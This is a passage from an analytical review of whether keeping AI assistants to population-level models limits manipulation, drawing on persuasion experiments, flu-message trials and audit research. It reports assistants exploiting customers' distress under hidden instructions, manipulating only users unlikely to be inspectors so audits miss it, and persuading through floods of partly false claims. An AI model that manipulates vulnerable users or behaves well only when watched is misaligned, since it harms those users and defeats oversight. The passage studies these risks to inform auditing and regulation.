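Shchetkina and Berman applied these ideas to two field trials of text messages that encouraged people to get a flu vaccination. One trial tested 22 messages on about 690,000 people, who could get the vaccine at Walmart. The other tested 19 messages on about 75,000 patients with upcoming appointments at Penn Medicine or Geisinger Health, two health systems in the north-eastern United States. Shchetkina and Berman used 70% of each dataset to learn which messages suited which people, and the rest to estimate what the vaccination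 rate would have been if everyone had received the message recommended for them.

In the Walmart trial, the best single message produced a vaccination rate of 31.2% and the best of five personalization methods produced 32.4%, a relative gain of 4%. In the Penn–Geisinger trial, the rates were 31.5% and 37.3%, a relative gain of 18%. The other four methods gained between 0% and 3% in the Walmart trial and between 3% and 11% in the Penn–Geisinger trial. The 1.2-percentage-point difference in the Walmart trial is not much larger than the uncertainty in the estimates.

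Most of the difference between the trials seems to come from what the researchers knew about people. The Walmart data included people's age, sex, race, insurance, health information and the average income in their postal area. The Penn–Geisinger data added vaccination history, smoking, height, weight and marital status. Using all the available information, Shchetkina and Berman estimated a spread between people of 7.8 points in the Walmart trial and 26.7 points in the Penn–Geisinger trial. When they used only the kinds of information that both trials collected, the Penn–Geisinger spread fell to 8.9 points. According to their model, a spread as low as Walmart's would have eliminated the Penn–Geisinger gain.

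This is reasonable evidence for premise 2. The two trials used similar messages for the same purpose, and the large gain appeared only where the data included more personal detail. Much of the Walmart information was the sort a group-level model could use, and it added little. But there were only two trials, and they may understate what personalization can do, because the people who wrote the messages wanted each one to work well in general and did not try to make different messages appeal to different people.

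### What the formula leaves out

*Voter preferences, voter manipulation, voter analytics*, an article about political campaigns, distinguishes targeting (choosing whom to send a message to) from tailoring (writing different versions for different people). The formula measures only the benefit of choosing between versions. A fraudulent offer might fool 2 people in every 100 and prompt 10 others to complain. Sending it to 10,000 people would then produce 200 victims and 1,000 complaints. With a list of the 200 people most likely to fall for it, the fraudster could find nearly as many victims with hardly any complaints. The formula would show no gain, because there is only one message and its effect on each person is unchanged. Adding silence as a second message would not help, because the formula counts people's responses to the offer, not the complaints avoided.

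Timing is also missing from both flu trials, which assigned people to an intervention once and did not adapt it to them afterwards. The assistant with the lonely customer, by contrast, gained its advantage by waiting until eleven at night. An analyst could in principle treat the same words sent at different hours as different messages, but measuring how each person responds at each hour would require far more data.

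The formula also treats each person's responses as fixed, but in a long relationship, earlier conversations can change how a person responds to later ones. Carroll and colleagues note that a recommender system cannot get a user addicted in a single step, but might do so over many. After an assistant has spent months listening to someone's troubles, that person might agree to a request they would have refused in the first week.

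Perhaps the most important thing the argument omits about language models is that they can write a new message for each person. Even choosing from more existing messages can greatly increase the gain. If all messages work equally well on average, σ is 10 points and the correlation ρ between responses to any two messages is 0.5, the gain is about 4 points with two messages, 10.9 with ten and 17.7 with a hundred, provided that the persuader can always identify the best one for each person. But Shchetkina and Berman's simulations show that adding messages can shrink the gain if a few are much better than the rest, because a larger selection is more likely to include one that works on nearly everyone. An appeal written around one customer's recent divorce, however, has little in common with a general appeal, so responses to the two should be less correlated. In both flu trials, Shchetkina and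 Berman estimated that a 1% reduction in correlation would raise the gain by more than a 1% improvement in any other factor they tested would.

### Keeping detail out, and what it costs

Premise 3, that developers can keep individual detail out, has to hold for training data, user profiles and the conversation. The flu trials suggest that partial success could be worthwhile, since the most personal data accounted for most of the gain. But an assistant that reads a long conversation may learn more than a hospital's records contain, and it can keep asking questions.

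Premise 4, that the loss is acceptable, is in tension with premise 2. The same formula applies whether or not the sender is honest, so where individual detail would greatly help a manipulator, it may also greatly help a doctor or a tutor. In the Penn–Geisinger trial, a ban on personalized messages would have meant about 58 fewer vaccinations per 1,000 patients, if the estimate for the best method is right. The two premises are most compatible where the information that helps a manipulator differs from the information that makes an assistant useful. For example, a tutor can benefit from knowing that a child likes football without knowing that the child is lonely.

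### The argument from detection

Another argument for population-level models is that they make manipulation easier to detect. This would hold even if individual detail did not make manipulation more effective. An assistant that manipulates everyone in the same way will also manipulate testers, journalists and suspicious customers, whereas one that manipulates only certain people can behave well whenever an inspector is likely to be watching.

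Political advertising provides a precedent. Saunders (2020), in *Dark Advertising and the Democratic Process*, discusses online advertisements that campaigns send privately to selected voters. These are hard for journalists to track and for opponents to challenge, and they let a campaign promise opposite things to different groups. Vote Leave, the official campaign for Britain to leave the European Union, put about 98% of its marketing budget into digital advertising. Its director, Dominic Cummings, later wrote that no report had covered how the campaign spent this money, while a few posters had received plenty of coverage. Saunders does not think that private messages are always harmful, and imagines a healthy democracy in which honest parties correspond privately with voters under regulatory oversight. The objection is that real parties are not always honest, and public discussion helps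 keep them in check.

Targeting makes manipulation harder to detect in tests. If an assistant manipulates everyone, one conversation may be enough to expose it. If it manipulates 1 user in 50, auditors need a random sample of 149 users for a 95% chance of including at least one victim. At 1 in 10,000, they need about 30,000. These figures assume that the auditors examine real users or realistic imitations. If the assistant manipulates only people who mention being alone, and no test script mentions it, running more tests will not expose the manipulation. The models that learned to target 2% of simulated users often looked no worse than before on standard tests.

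In *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) studied whether an auditor can recognize manipulation from a conversation alone. They gave 15 language models the role of a company's customer assistant, with a hidden instruction to promote an option the model would not otherwise have recommended. In one example, an airline customer who says money is extremely tight has to choose between a $420 refund and a $150 travel voucher. The model always recommended the refund without the instruction, but with it, the model recommended the voucher and gave the customer's lack of money as the reason.

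Fourteen of the 15 models followed such instructions. The exception, GPT-6.1-sol, promoted the company's option in no more than 2.1% of replies. Twelve models used customers' distress or money troubles to support the company's goal. To establish that the models were targeting vulnerable customers, Jiang and colleagues compared pairs of messages that differed in one sentence, such as "Money is extremely tight for me right now" and "Money is not an issue for me right now". Across the nine open-source models, money trouble raised the rate of exploitation by 10.4 percentage points more than the matching statement did. An ordinary auditor cannot make this comparison because they see only one message from each pair.

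Jiang and colleagues also trained classifiers to detect when an assistant was using a customer's situation to push an option. Given only the reply, the classifiers were right 79% of the time, but they did worse on kinds of vulnerability missing from their training data. The test sets contained equal numbers of exploitative and other replies, which makes the task easier than it would be in practice. If only 1 reply in 100 were exploitative, and a classifier were right 79% of the time on both kinds, then out of 10,000 replies it would correctly flag 79 and wrongly flag 2,079.

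Better methods could narrow the gap between finding general manipulation and finding targeted manipulation. *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026) proposes running many artificial users on a platform and varying their characteristics, so that researchers can ask, for example, what the system would have shown an older person. In *BLOOM-WILT*, Skapars and Manino (2026) address the problem that a model in public use has far more conversations than any test can cover. Their method searches for conversations that bring out a chosen behaviour and revises its approach after each round. It beat a baseline method in 30 of 32 combinations of model and behaviour. With both methods, auditors have to choose which characteristics or behaviours to test.

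*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a way for auditors to look for behaviour that appears only under certain conditions, without knowing in advance what that behaviour is. The method examines a model's internal activity for signs of it. One of the test models became manipulatively romantic with users who disclosed acute emotional vulnerability. The method requires access to the model's internals, which a customer or consumer organization usually doesn't have.

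A strictly population-level assistant would make much of this work unnecessary, because it would treat everyone who gave it the same task the same way. But detecting manipulation does not stop it. Jiang and colleagues cite a survey of about 11,000 shopping websites, 11% of which used dark patterns, or designs that steer users against their own interests. Any regulator could have seen those designs, because they were on public pages.

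## Experiments comparing tailored with generic persuasion

Easier detection is a secondary argument for population-level models. The main argument depends on premise 2, that information about an individual makes manipulating that person much more effective. The flu trials tested a similar claim, but with a fixed set of messages. A language model can write a new argument for each person and change it as the person replies. Several research groups have compared these tailored arguments with generic ones.

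The largest comparison is *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025), with 76,977 responses from 42,357 adults in the United Kingdom. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, discussed it with one of 19 language models instructed to argue for one side, and then rated it again. Conversations lasted nine minutes on average. The researchers measured persuasion by comparing participants' final ratings with those of a control group that had no such conversation.

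### What a profile adds

Hackenburg and colleagues personalized the conversations in three ways. The simplest was to add the participant's starting rating, and their written explanation of it, to the model's instructions. Another was to train models further on persuasive conversations, about half of which came with a fuller profile of the participant that added nine facts, such as age, education, party and trust in AI.

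The third way used a separate scoring model to predict how far each possible reply would shift the participant's opinion. At every turn, the language model drafted at least 12 replies, and the system sent the one with the largest predicted shift. In about half of these conversations, chosen at random, the scoring model could also read the participant's profile. Hackenburg and colleagues call it a reward model, but it predicts opinion change instead of approval, and it selects replies instead of training the model that writes them.

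Averaged over the three methods, personalization added 0.43 percentage points to a persuasive effect of 8.5 points, an increase of about a twentieth. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.22 to 0.64, so the average gain is probably real but well below one point. Eleven separate estimates, for different methods and groups of models, ranged from −0.20 to +0.94 points. The two highest came from open-source Llama models whose replies the scoring model had selected using the profile. These separate estimates are much less certain than the average, and the interval for the highest extends to 1.81 points.

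Other changes made more difference. Telling a model to supply plenty of facts and evidence made it about 2.3 points more persuasive than telling it only to "be as persuasive as you can". The scoring model raised the effect of a small Llama model from 5.9 points to 9.0. Two versions of GPT-4o, apparently the same size, differed by 3.5 points because OpenAI had trained them differently after the initial stage. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that ten times as much computing power in the initial training would add 1.6 points.

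The contrast is weaker for models that their developers had already trained extensively, such as GPT-4.5. On these, the scoring model added only 0.63 points on average, not much more than personalization did. The benefit of the factual instruction also seems to depend on the model. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, gave the same instruction to four other models in an experiment with 12,988 people and found no overall benefit. With GPT-4.1, the instruction reduced the model's effect on the share of people who took the model's side from 17.1 percentage points to 12.7. They did not test personalization, so their results do not change the 0.43-point estimate.

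Where the factual instruction worked, it seems to have done so by increasing the number of factual claims. In Hackenburg and colleagues' data, each additional checkable claim in a conversation was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o had the factual instruction, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The researchers estimate that the most persuasive combinations of model, training and instructions shifted opinions by 15.9 points on average, and by 26.1 points among people who initially disagreed. About 30% of the claims in those conversations were inaccurate. The false claims were probably a by-product, since telling a model to invent facts produced more of them but no detectable increase in persuasion.

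A month after talking to GPT-4o, participants still showed between 36% and 42% of the original change. A model can overwhelm somebody with claims without having a profile of them, so a rule requiring population-level models would leave this method available.

### Untailored conversations and untailored messages

The 0.43-point difference in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments shows only how much a user profile adds to what a model can infer from the conversation. Participants in the untailored group still had a live conversation. The model had no profile of them, but it could read everything they typed and respond to it, and so could the scoring model. The figure therefore does not capture the whole difference between a population-level and an individual-level model.

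They also had some participants read a 200-word message written by the model instead of talking to it. Conversation was more persuasive than the message by 2.9 points for GPT-4o and 3.6 points for GPT-4.5. Part of the difference may come from adapting to the individual, but a conversation also takes longer and leaves room for more claims. Researchers could separate these effects by showing some participants replies that the model had written for somebody else.

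*Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) compared single messages more cleanly. In two experiments with about 1,800 Americans each, GPT-4 argued against people's existing views on immigration or on the teaching of controversial topics in schools. The prompt for the generic message told GPT-4 only which side to argue. The prompt for the tailored message also gave the reader's age, gender, race, religion, income, occupation, education, home city and politics, and told GPT-4 to use these details without mentioning them.

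Both kinds of message changed opinions by a few points, and neither was clearly better. Only about 300 people read each kind in each experiment, so Argyle and colleagues could reliably detect only differences larger than about 1.5 points. They would probably have missed a gain as small as the one Hackenburg and colleagues found. Their result rules out a large advantage for this kind of tailoring, but not a small one.

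The experiment by Argyle and colleagues also tested only a narrow form of tailoring. They had another model summarize the main argument of each message, and found that tailored and generic messages made largely the same arguments in different styles. They did this deliberately, to isolate the effect of customization from the quality of the argument. But somebody who knew a person well might choose a different argument. For example, a sales assistant that knew about a customer's divorce could sell a holiday as a fresh start, which is a different reason to buy it.

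An earlier experiment had a similar result. In *Evaluating the Persuasive Influence of Political Microtargeting with Large Language Models* (Hackenburg and Margetts, 2024), GPT-4 wrote political messages for 8,587 people. Messages tailored to the reader's demographic and political details shifted opinions by 4.8 points, and generic messages shifted them by 6.2, a difference that could easily have arisen by chance. Varying the number and type of personal details did not change the result.

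### The choice of comparison

Several studies that seem to favour tailoring compare it with something other than a good generic message. For example, *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) assigned 900 people to short debates against either another person or GPT-4, and gave some of the opponents basic personal information about the participant. Excluding cases where the two were equally persuasive, GPT-4 with this information was more persuasive than a human opponent 64.4% of the time, an 81% increase in odds (95% confidence interval 26% to 161%).

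That result shows that GPT-4 with the information can out-argue ordinary people, but it doesn't separate the effect of the information from the effect of using GPT-4. Testing premise 2 requires comparing GPT-4 with the information to GPT-4 without it. Without the information, GPT-4 had a smaller lead over human opponents, and that lead was not statistically significant. This hints that the information helped, but two groups that hardly differ can produce one significant result and one non-significant one.

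Other researchers have compared messages that suit the reader with messages that suit somebody else. *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* (Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky, 2024) did this with openness to experience, a personality trait that distinguishes people who seek novelty from people who prefer the familiar. In its first two studies, 440 and 804 people in Britain rated ten real political advertisements from Facebook. A language model had estimated the level of openness that each advertisement's wording would appeal to. The further this estimate was from a participant's own openness, the less persuasive the participant found the advertisement.

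Simchon and colleagues then asked GPT-3 and ChatGPT to rewrite advertisements for people high or low in openness. Matching ChatGPT's versions to people's openness still had an effect, but less than half as large as with the original advertisements. With GPT-3's versions, the effect narrowly missed statistical significance. In a simulation, replacing a typical mismatch with a perfect match raised the number of people persuaded by 2,490 in every 100,000. The researchers counted people as persuaded if they rated an advertisement above the middle of the scale, which is much less than changing their vote.

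These studies did not test a generic advertisement, so it is unclear whether matched advertisements did better because they suited readers or mismatched ones did worse because they irritated them. In the second case, sending everyone a neutral version would work as well as tailoring.

Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg (2026), in *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?*, included all three kinds of message in the same experiments. They tested a group-level model, dividing people into 24 groups by age, gender, politics and religiosity. In each of two experiments, about 650 Americans read six social media posts asking for donations to cancer charities. Some posts were generic, some addressed the reader's group, and some addressed the opposite group. For example, an older, religious, right-leaning man might see a post aimed at young, non-religious, left-leaning women. People wrote half the posts and GPT-4.5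 wrote the rest. Readers rated each post, could like or dislike it, and could divide a ten-cent bonus between themselves and the charities.

The table shows some results from the second experiment.

| Measure | Generic post | Post for the reader's own group | Post for the opposite group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rated persuasiveness of AI-written posts, from 1 to 7 | 4.94 | 4.93 | 4.55 |
| Average reaction to AI-written posts, from −1 (dislike) to 1 (like) | 0.65 | 0.68 | 0.46 |
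| Share of the bonus donated, all posts | 11.1% | 13.7% | 11.0% |

In the first row, posts tailored to the reader's own group scored 0.38 points higher than posts tailored to the opposite group, but no higher than generic posts. The whole difference came from mismatched posts doing worse, but without the generic posts for comparison, it would have looked like a benefit of tailoring. The reactions in the second row follow nearly the same pattern. Mismatched tailoring could also explain Simchon and colleagues' results, although the two teams tailored to different traits.

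Researchers can also overestimate the effect of personalization if they give it to every participant. *Personalized to Persuade* (Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang, 2026) describes four political experiments by Lin and colleagues. In the first three, every participant talked to a chatbot that used their stated political preferences, and a later analysis of the conversations ranked personalization as the most effective strategy. The fourth included people who received no personalization and found no significant difference between them and the others. Yazan and colleagues raise the same problem with an experiment by Costello and colleagues, in which a chatbot weakened people's belief in conspiracy theories. All the conversations intended to change people's minds were personalized, so the experiment can't show how much the personalization contributed.

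### Ratings, opinions and decisions

The studies also disagree because they measure different things, and a message that people rate as persuasive may not change what they do. The donations in the third row of the table favour tailoring. Posts tailored to the reader's own group received 13.7% of the bonus, compared with 11.1% for generic posts, a statistically significant difference. It came to about a quarter of a cent per post, and the researchers had supplied the money.

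In the first experiment, tailored posts raised no more than generic ones. Caffier and colleagues suggest that the second experiment had a different result because different people wrote the posts. Students and researchers trained in the behavioural sciences wrote for all 24 groups in the first experiment, whereas members of the public wrote for people like themselves and competed for a prize in the second. But the AI-written posts were the same in both experiments, and the effect of tailoring in the second did not differ detectably between human and AI writing. At least part of the change could therefore plausibly be due to chance.

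Caffier and colleagues also warn charities that a message tailored to the wrong person can do worse than a generic one. This was clear in ratings and likes of the AI-written posts, but not in donations. In the second experiment, posts tailored to the opposite group raised 11.0% of the bonus, almost exactly as much as generic posts. A manipulator who guesses wrong about people may therefore lose some goodwill but not much money.

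Opinions and decisions also diverged in Yazan and colleagues' own experiment. The researchers told 407 people in Britain about an invented city that needed flood barriers, and about experts who recommended setting money aside for the project's risks. Participants decided whether to approve this budget and rated their confidence in the experts from 0 to 100. An assistant built on GPT-5.4 then argued that the experts had exaggerated the risks. It used the same counterarguments with everyone, but with half the participants it openly explained them in terms of the person's work, studies or hobbies. A keen gardener might get an explanation about drainage. The researchers also varied the assistant's tone between neutral and warm, and the warm version used praise and emojis.

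The neutral assistant that ignored people's backgrounds was the most persuasive. Adding the background references reduced its effect on confidence in the experts by about 7 points, and adding warmth alone reduced it by about as much. An assistant with both features was roughly as persuasive as one with neither. But when participants decided again, there was no detectable difference between the assistants. With each one, between 54% and 60% of those who had first approved the budget now rejected it.

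The 7-point loss is a tentative result. The sample was large enough to reliably detect only effects about a third larger, and the loss was no longer significant once the researchers adjusted for the length and readability of the answers. Dilution may explain the loss, since the tailored answers were about 21 words longer and the extra words connected the subject to gardening or accounting without adding to the case against the budget. The experiment is a fair test of a common kind of personalization, in which a chatbot works a stored fact about the user into its answer, but it does not test the use of personal information to choose which argument to make.

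### What the persuader knows

Having a lot of information about people may help a persuader little if it is the wrong information. *Quantifying the Potential Persuasive Returns to Political Microtargeting* (Tappin, Wittenberg et al., 2023) showed that a little information could be enough. The researchers tested political advertisements on a sample of Americans and used machine learning to predict which advertisement would work best on which sort of person. When all the advertisements concerned the same policy, they estimated that targeting was at least 70% more effective on average than the alternatives tested, though the advantage appeared mainly on one of the two policies. They found no evidence that targeting by several attributes worked better than targeting by one.

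This finding suggests a problem with banning individual-level models but allowing group-level ones. If a single attribute such as party allegiance provides most of the benefit of tailoring, a group-level model can provide that benefit too. A strictly population-level model would remove it, but would also prevent an assistant from adapting to whether the user is a child, for example. However, the finding comes from a choice among existing advertisements, and a model that writes its own might benefit from more detail.

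The gains in the political experiments may have been small because of the kind of detail the researchers supplied. Yazan and colleagues cite Teeny and Matz's argument that tailoring to demographic facts should not help if those facts don't matter to people. On this view, personality or moral values would be a better basis for tailoring. Simchon and colleagues' results offer some support, but they did not test a generic advertisement, so their results cannot show how much personality adds. Hackenburg and colleagues instead take their small effect as a sign that people vary little in which messages persuade them best. Tailoring can help only if people do vary in this way, as the formula for the gain from personalization implies. Their experiments cannot fully separate the two explanations, because a model that misses the relevant differences between people will also produce a small gain.

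Information directly relevant to a choice may help persuasion much more than a general profile does. In Moore and colleagues' game, o3's success rate with people more than doubled when it could see the facts that determined which policy they would prefer. That result is fragile, but the increase is much larger than the twentieth that a political profile added in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments.

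*Sensed but Not Told* (Wei, Qu and colleagues, 2026) used an unusual kind of personal information, measurements of the body. In the experiment, 24 people wore virtual-reality headsets that measured their heart rate and pupil size. Each person had four spoken conversations with a chatbot built on GPT-4 Turbo, which argued against an opinion they held. In two of these conversations, the chatbot received the measurements after every turn. Participants did not know the chatbot could receive them until halfway through the session.

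Before participants knew when the chatbot had the measurements, they rated its persuasiveness at 3.75 out of 7 when it had them and 2.33 when it did not. Across all four conversations, their opinions, measured on a scale from 1 to 7, moved 0.57 points further towards the chatbot's side when it had the measurements. That is nearly a tenth of the scale, and far more than the effect of a written profile in the political experiments. However, the sample was so small that the confidence interval runs from about 1% to 18% of the scale.

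Wei and colleagues also changed two things at once, giving the chatbot both the measurements and instructions to infer the person's state, choose a tone and adapt its reply. In a preliminary test, judges nearly always recognized adaptation to emotion when a model had both the measurements and an instruction to use them. They recognized it 15% of the time with the instruction alone and 3% with the measurements alone. The combination clearly changes what the model writes, but the test does not show that the model identifies emotions correctly. The chatbot with measurements also asked fewer questions and made more plain statements, which could be persuasive regardless of the listener's heart rate. A useful control would give the chatbot the same instructions and another person's heart rate.

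After participants learned about the measurements, the difference in rated persuasiveness fell to 0.33 points and was no longer significant. Awareness may have made them more resistant, but they always learned this in the second half of the session, so they may have been getting used to the chatbot. The experiment is weak evidence for a large effect, but it is the only one of these studies in which the persuader received information about a person's state from moment to moment. The assistant that waits until a customer is lonely to make its offer needs that kind of information, and couldn't work out the timing from the customer's party allegiance or a list of hobbies.

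### From persuasion to manipulation

All of these studies measured short-term persuasion of adults who had agreed to take part, so they test the manipulation of vulnerable people only indirectly. The persuaders mostly gave arguments, which isn't in itself manipulation, though false claims and hidden monitoring come closer. Topics included immigration, flood barriers and charity posts. No study tested whether an assistant that knew about a person's debts could sell them a loan they couldn't afford, and researchers could hardly run that experiment ethically. Even Wei and colleagues, who concealed their use of heart-rate data, kept to everyday opinions and avoided personal decisions about health, money or safety.

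Short experiments could exaggerate the effect of both tailored and generic persuasion, because people in paid studies read messages and finish conversations that they might ignore at home. They could also understate the effect of tailoring, because a model with nine facts about a person and nine minutes to talk has much less to work with than a companion app that someone has confided in for a year. Most of the models tested also date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may make better use of a profile.

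An average can also hide a serious effect on a few people. Suppose tailoring makes no difference to 98% of people but adds 20 points to the effect on the other 2%. The average gain is then 0.4 points, about what Hackenburg and colleagues found. Their results don't show that such a minority exists, and a small gain for everybody would produce the same average. Argyle and colleagues compared people with different starting opinions and generally found no difference between tailored and generic messages in any group. But grouping people by their opinions on immigration would not identify an exploitable minority like the one in the earlier experiment with simulated users.

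## Weaknesses that most people share

The main objection to population-level models is that an assistant does not need to find an exploitable minority if the same tactic works on nearly everyone. The small measured gain from tailoring supports this objection.

### Common biases and personal ones

In *Taking Behavioralism Seriously*, the legal scholars Hanson and Kysar (1999) started from psychological research on biases, which are systematic errors of judgement. For example, people tend to estimate numbers close to a figure they have just seen, and to stick with whichever option is already in place. Hanson and Kysar stressed that such errors are predictable, hard to unlearn, and made by educated people too.

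Other lawyers had treated biases as fixed and thought a regulator could correct for them by, say, rewording a hazard warning. Hanson and Kysar replied that a manufacturer that wants customers to underestimate a danger can use its advertising, promotions and prices to undo the warning. They called this "market manipulation" and thought the profit motive would make it common. In a companion article, they surveyed evidence of it in supermarkets, petrol stations and, above all, the cigarette industry.

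Exploiting a weakness that most people share doesn't require a record of any individual. A price of $9.99 looks closer to $9 than to $10, and a shop can print the same label for everyone.

*Digital Market Manipulation* (Calo, 2014) uses the $9.99 price to illustrate an older kind of manipulation, which exploits common biases, and argues that data makes a new kind possible. Firms could discover how each consumer departs from rational choice, then approach them when they are most vulnerable. In one example, an obese man who is trying not to snack gets a text from the nearest doughnut shop when he is least likely to resist. Calo considered the effects of the older kind widespread but limited, such as a consumer paying a little extra or buying something on impulse. If that is right, the proposal looks attractive, because systems that could exploit only common biases would do only marginal harm.

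Calo's own article gives some reasons for doubt. For example, a footnote describes auctions that charge people for each bid. These auctions exploit optimism and people's attachment to what they feel they already own, and they reportedly made profits of up to 500% on ordinary consumer goods.

The method Calo expected firms to use for finding new weaknesses is also population-level. A firm would compare millions of transactions with a model of rational choice, look for circumstances in which customers depart from the model to the firm's benefit, and wait for those circumstances to recur. The firm wouldn't need to know why the pattern existed. Calo imagines shoppers who pay more for silver jewellery after a power cut. A model that predicts more impulse buying after power cuts, or late at night, relies on facts about the situation rather than the person, so it makes the same prediction for every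 customer. The assistant that holds its offer back until eleven o'clock could get some of its advantage this way, by treating every customer as though they were lonely at that hour.

Calo also points out that a bias found in an experiment is an average, and that some participants don't show it at all. A manipulator can still exploit the bias without knowing in advance who has it. If a seller shows every customer the same countdown clock, the susceptible ones will identify themselves by buying. The seller needs to identify them beforehand only if showing the clock to the others causes problems, such as complaints.

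### Products that look better than they are

*When Big Data Enables Behavioral Manipulation* (Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues, 2024) presents a mathematical model of a platform that learns what misleads its users. The platform offers a user one product at a time. Each product is either good, and worth 1 to the user, or bad, and worth 0. The user learns which by buying it. A good product never produces bad news, while a bad one eventually does. If a bad product is "glossy", the bad news stays hidden until the gloss wears off. Gloss is anything that makes a bad product look good for a time, such as the slick graphics and easy early wins of some mobile games.

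In this model, the user pays what they expect the product to be worth, which is their estimate of the chance that it is good. Suppose that half of all products are good and that half of the bad ones are glossy. The user first pays 0.50. If no bad news arrives, the user grows more confident, because a bad product without gloss would probably have produced some by now. If the gloss never wears off, the estimate climbs towards 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.25), or about 0.67, so the buyer of a glossy product pays a rising price for something worthless.

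Without data, the platform knows no more than the user. It offers whichever product the user rates highest and moves on to the next one if bad news arrives. On average, the user breaks even. With data, the platform knows which products start out glossy, and the user doesn't realize this. The table shows the example's results if the user rates all the products equally.

| What the platform knows | How long gloss lasts | What the platform offers | User's average gain at first |
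|---|---|---|---|
| No more than the user | Any length | Any product | 0 |
| Which products are glossy | A short time | A product without gloss | +0.17 |
| Which products are glossy | A long time | A glossy product | −0.50 |

When gloss wears off soon, a glossy product loses its buyers quickly, so the platform does better by steering people away from it. Products without gloss are good two-thirds of the time in this example, and they cost the user 0.50. When gloss lasts, the platform does better by steering people towards glossy products. These are certain to be bad but keep their buyers for a long time, whereas a product without gloss has a one-in-three chance of being bad, in which case the user may find out and stop paying.

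A larger catalogue can make this worse. In the example, each product has a 25% chance of being glossy, so the platform has a 76% chance of having at least one glossy product to offer if it sells five products, and a 94% chance if it sells ten. Acemoglu and colleagues prove that adding another product makes the user worse off and the platform better off if gloss lasts long enough, the user rates the products about equally, and the catalogue is already large enough. An assistant that can write a fresh pitch for anything it sells may have much the same advantage as a platform with a very long catalogue.

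The model is ambiguous about whether the platform's knowledge concerns products or people. The equations treat gloss as a property of the product, but in the accompanying explanation, the platform estimates how glossy a product will seem to a particular user from the behaviour of similar users. The explanation therefore describes a group-level model of users, or a population-level one if the product seems glossy to everybody. The platform can profitably manipulate a user without knowing whether the product is good for them or when its gloss will wear off, both of which Acemoglu and colleagues expect to vary between individuals. A user who kept their own data secret would gain little protection, because the platform could learn what it needs from other users.

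This is a strong argument for the objection, but only a theoretical one. The model assumes that the platform identifies gloss perfectly and that users never suspect it of doing so. The second assumption is essential because, as Acemoglu and colleagues note, users who understood the platform's advantage could treat any offer other than their own favourite as a sign of manipulation, which would stop the platform from using what it knew.

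### More information, faster

Experiments with chatbots suggest that most people have difficulty coping with a large number of claims. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with several kinds of human persuader in 18,978 text conversations. In the main experiments, people in the UK rated their agreement with one of ten policy proposals, discussed it with a persuader for about 14 minutes, and then rated their agreement again. They did not know whether they were talking to a person or an AI. The researchers told the AI systems to persuade by providing information.

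The human persuaders were well prepared and well paid. Some were the top performers from an online persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants. Others were competitive debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the issues and did about eight hours of paid research. They later returned for eight hours of coaching, where they could practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their own past conversations. The table shows how far each group moved opinions compared with a chat about a non-political topic, and how much further the AI moved them.

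| Human persuaders | Change in opinion | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |

The AI's lead seems to come from how much it could write. Its replies averaged 294 words and appeared almost at once, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When the researchers made the AI write replies about as short and slow as the debaters' own, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The restriction also cut the number of checkable claims in a conversation from about 37 to 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in their persuasiveness, while the number of accurate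 claims accounted for only 75%. People were hardly more likely to think a persuader had made things up when more of its claims were false.

Hackenburg and colleagues could not tell why more claims persuade more people. Each claim might add a little, or a long list might make a case look strong regardless of its content. A longer list might also work because it is more likely to include the one argument that a particular person finds convincing. If so, a persuader who knows nothing about the listener can make up for it by using many arguments, while one with a good profile might choose the right argument first time. If each claim had a 5% chance of moving a particular listener, 12 claims would have a 46% chance of including at least one that works, and 37 claims would have an 85% chance.

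The approach worked on a wide range of people. The AI's lead over human persuaders was statistically significant on all ten issues and in 45 of 49 demographic, political and psychological subgroups, though it was somewhat smaller among people who knew more about the issue. These figures don't prove that one fixed script would work on everybody, because they measure the AI's lead rather than its whole effect, and the AI could still adapt to what people wrote.

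Whether this counts as manipulation is also debatable, since some of the AI models were more accurate on average than the humans. It could be called manipulation because people responded to the number of claims without being able to tell which were true. A persuader that knows this can persuade them by adding false claims, which bypasses their judgement instead of informing it.

### One tactic for every user

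Other experiments have tested tactics that are the same for everyone, so their designers needed to know only how people usually react. Calo describes a redesigned progress bar that made waits seem 11% shorter. In another experiment, people were more likely to admit to things like cheating or drug use on a website that looked casual than on one that looked formal. In others, people were more willing to answer a computer's personal question if the computer first gave a similar fact about itself, such as the year it was made.

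*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Ribeiro, 2026) reports two experiments in which 2,012 people chose an e-book to receive from a large catalogue, using either an ordinary search engine or a chatbot built on one of five leading language models. The researchers secretly picked a fifth of the books at random to be "sponsored" and promoted them in different ways. The sponsored books therefore suited any given reader no better than the others did, and without promotion they should have attracted about a fifth of the choices. The chatbot could still adapt its pitch to what the reader said. Hackenburg and colleagues cite these experiments as evidence that AI can persuade people to make purchases.

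Tactics that look more manipulative do not always work better. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* describes nine experiments by Google DeepMind with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. Participants discussed a public policy, an investment or a food supplement with a version of Google's Gemini 3 Pro that had a hidden goal. In the investment task, for example, Americans divided an imaginary $1,000 between a steady fund and a risky one while the model argued for one of them. The researchers told the model to use particular manipulative tactics with some participants, while with others they gave it only the goal and told it not to deceive anyone. A control group read cards that favoured one side.

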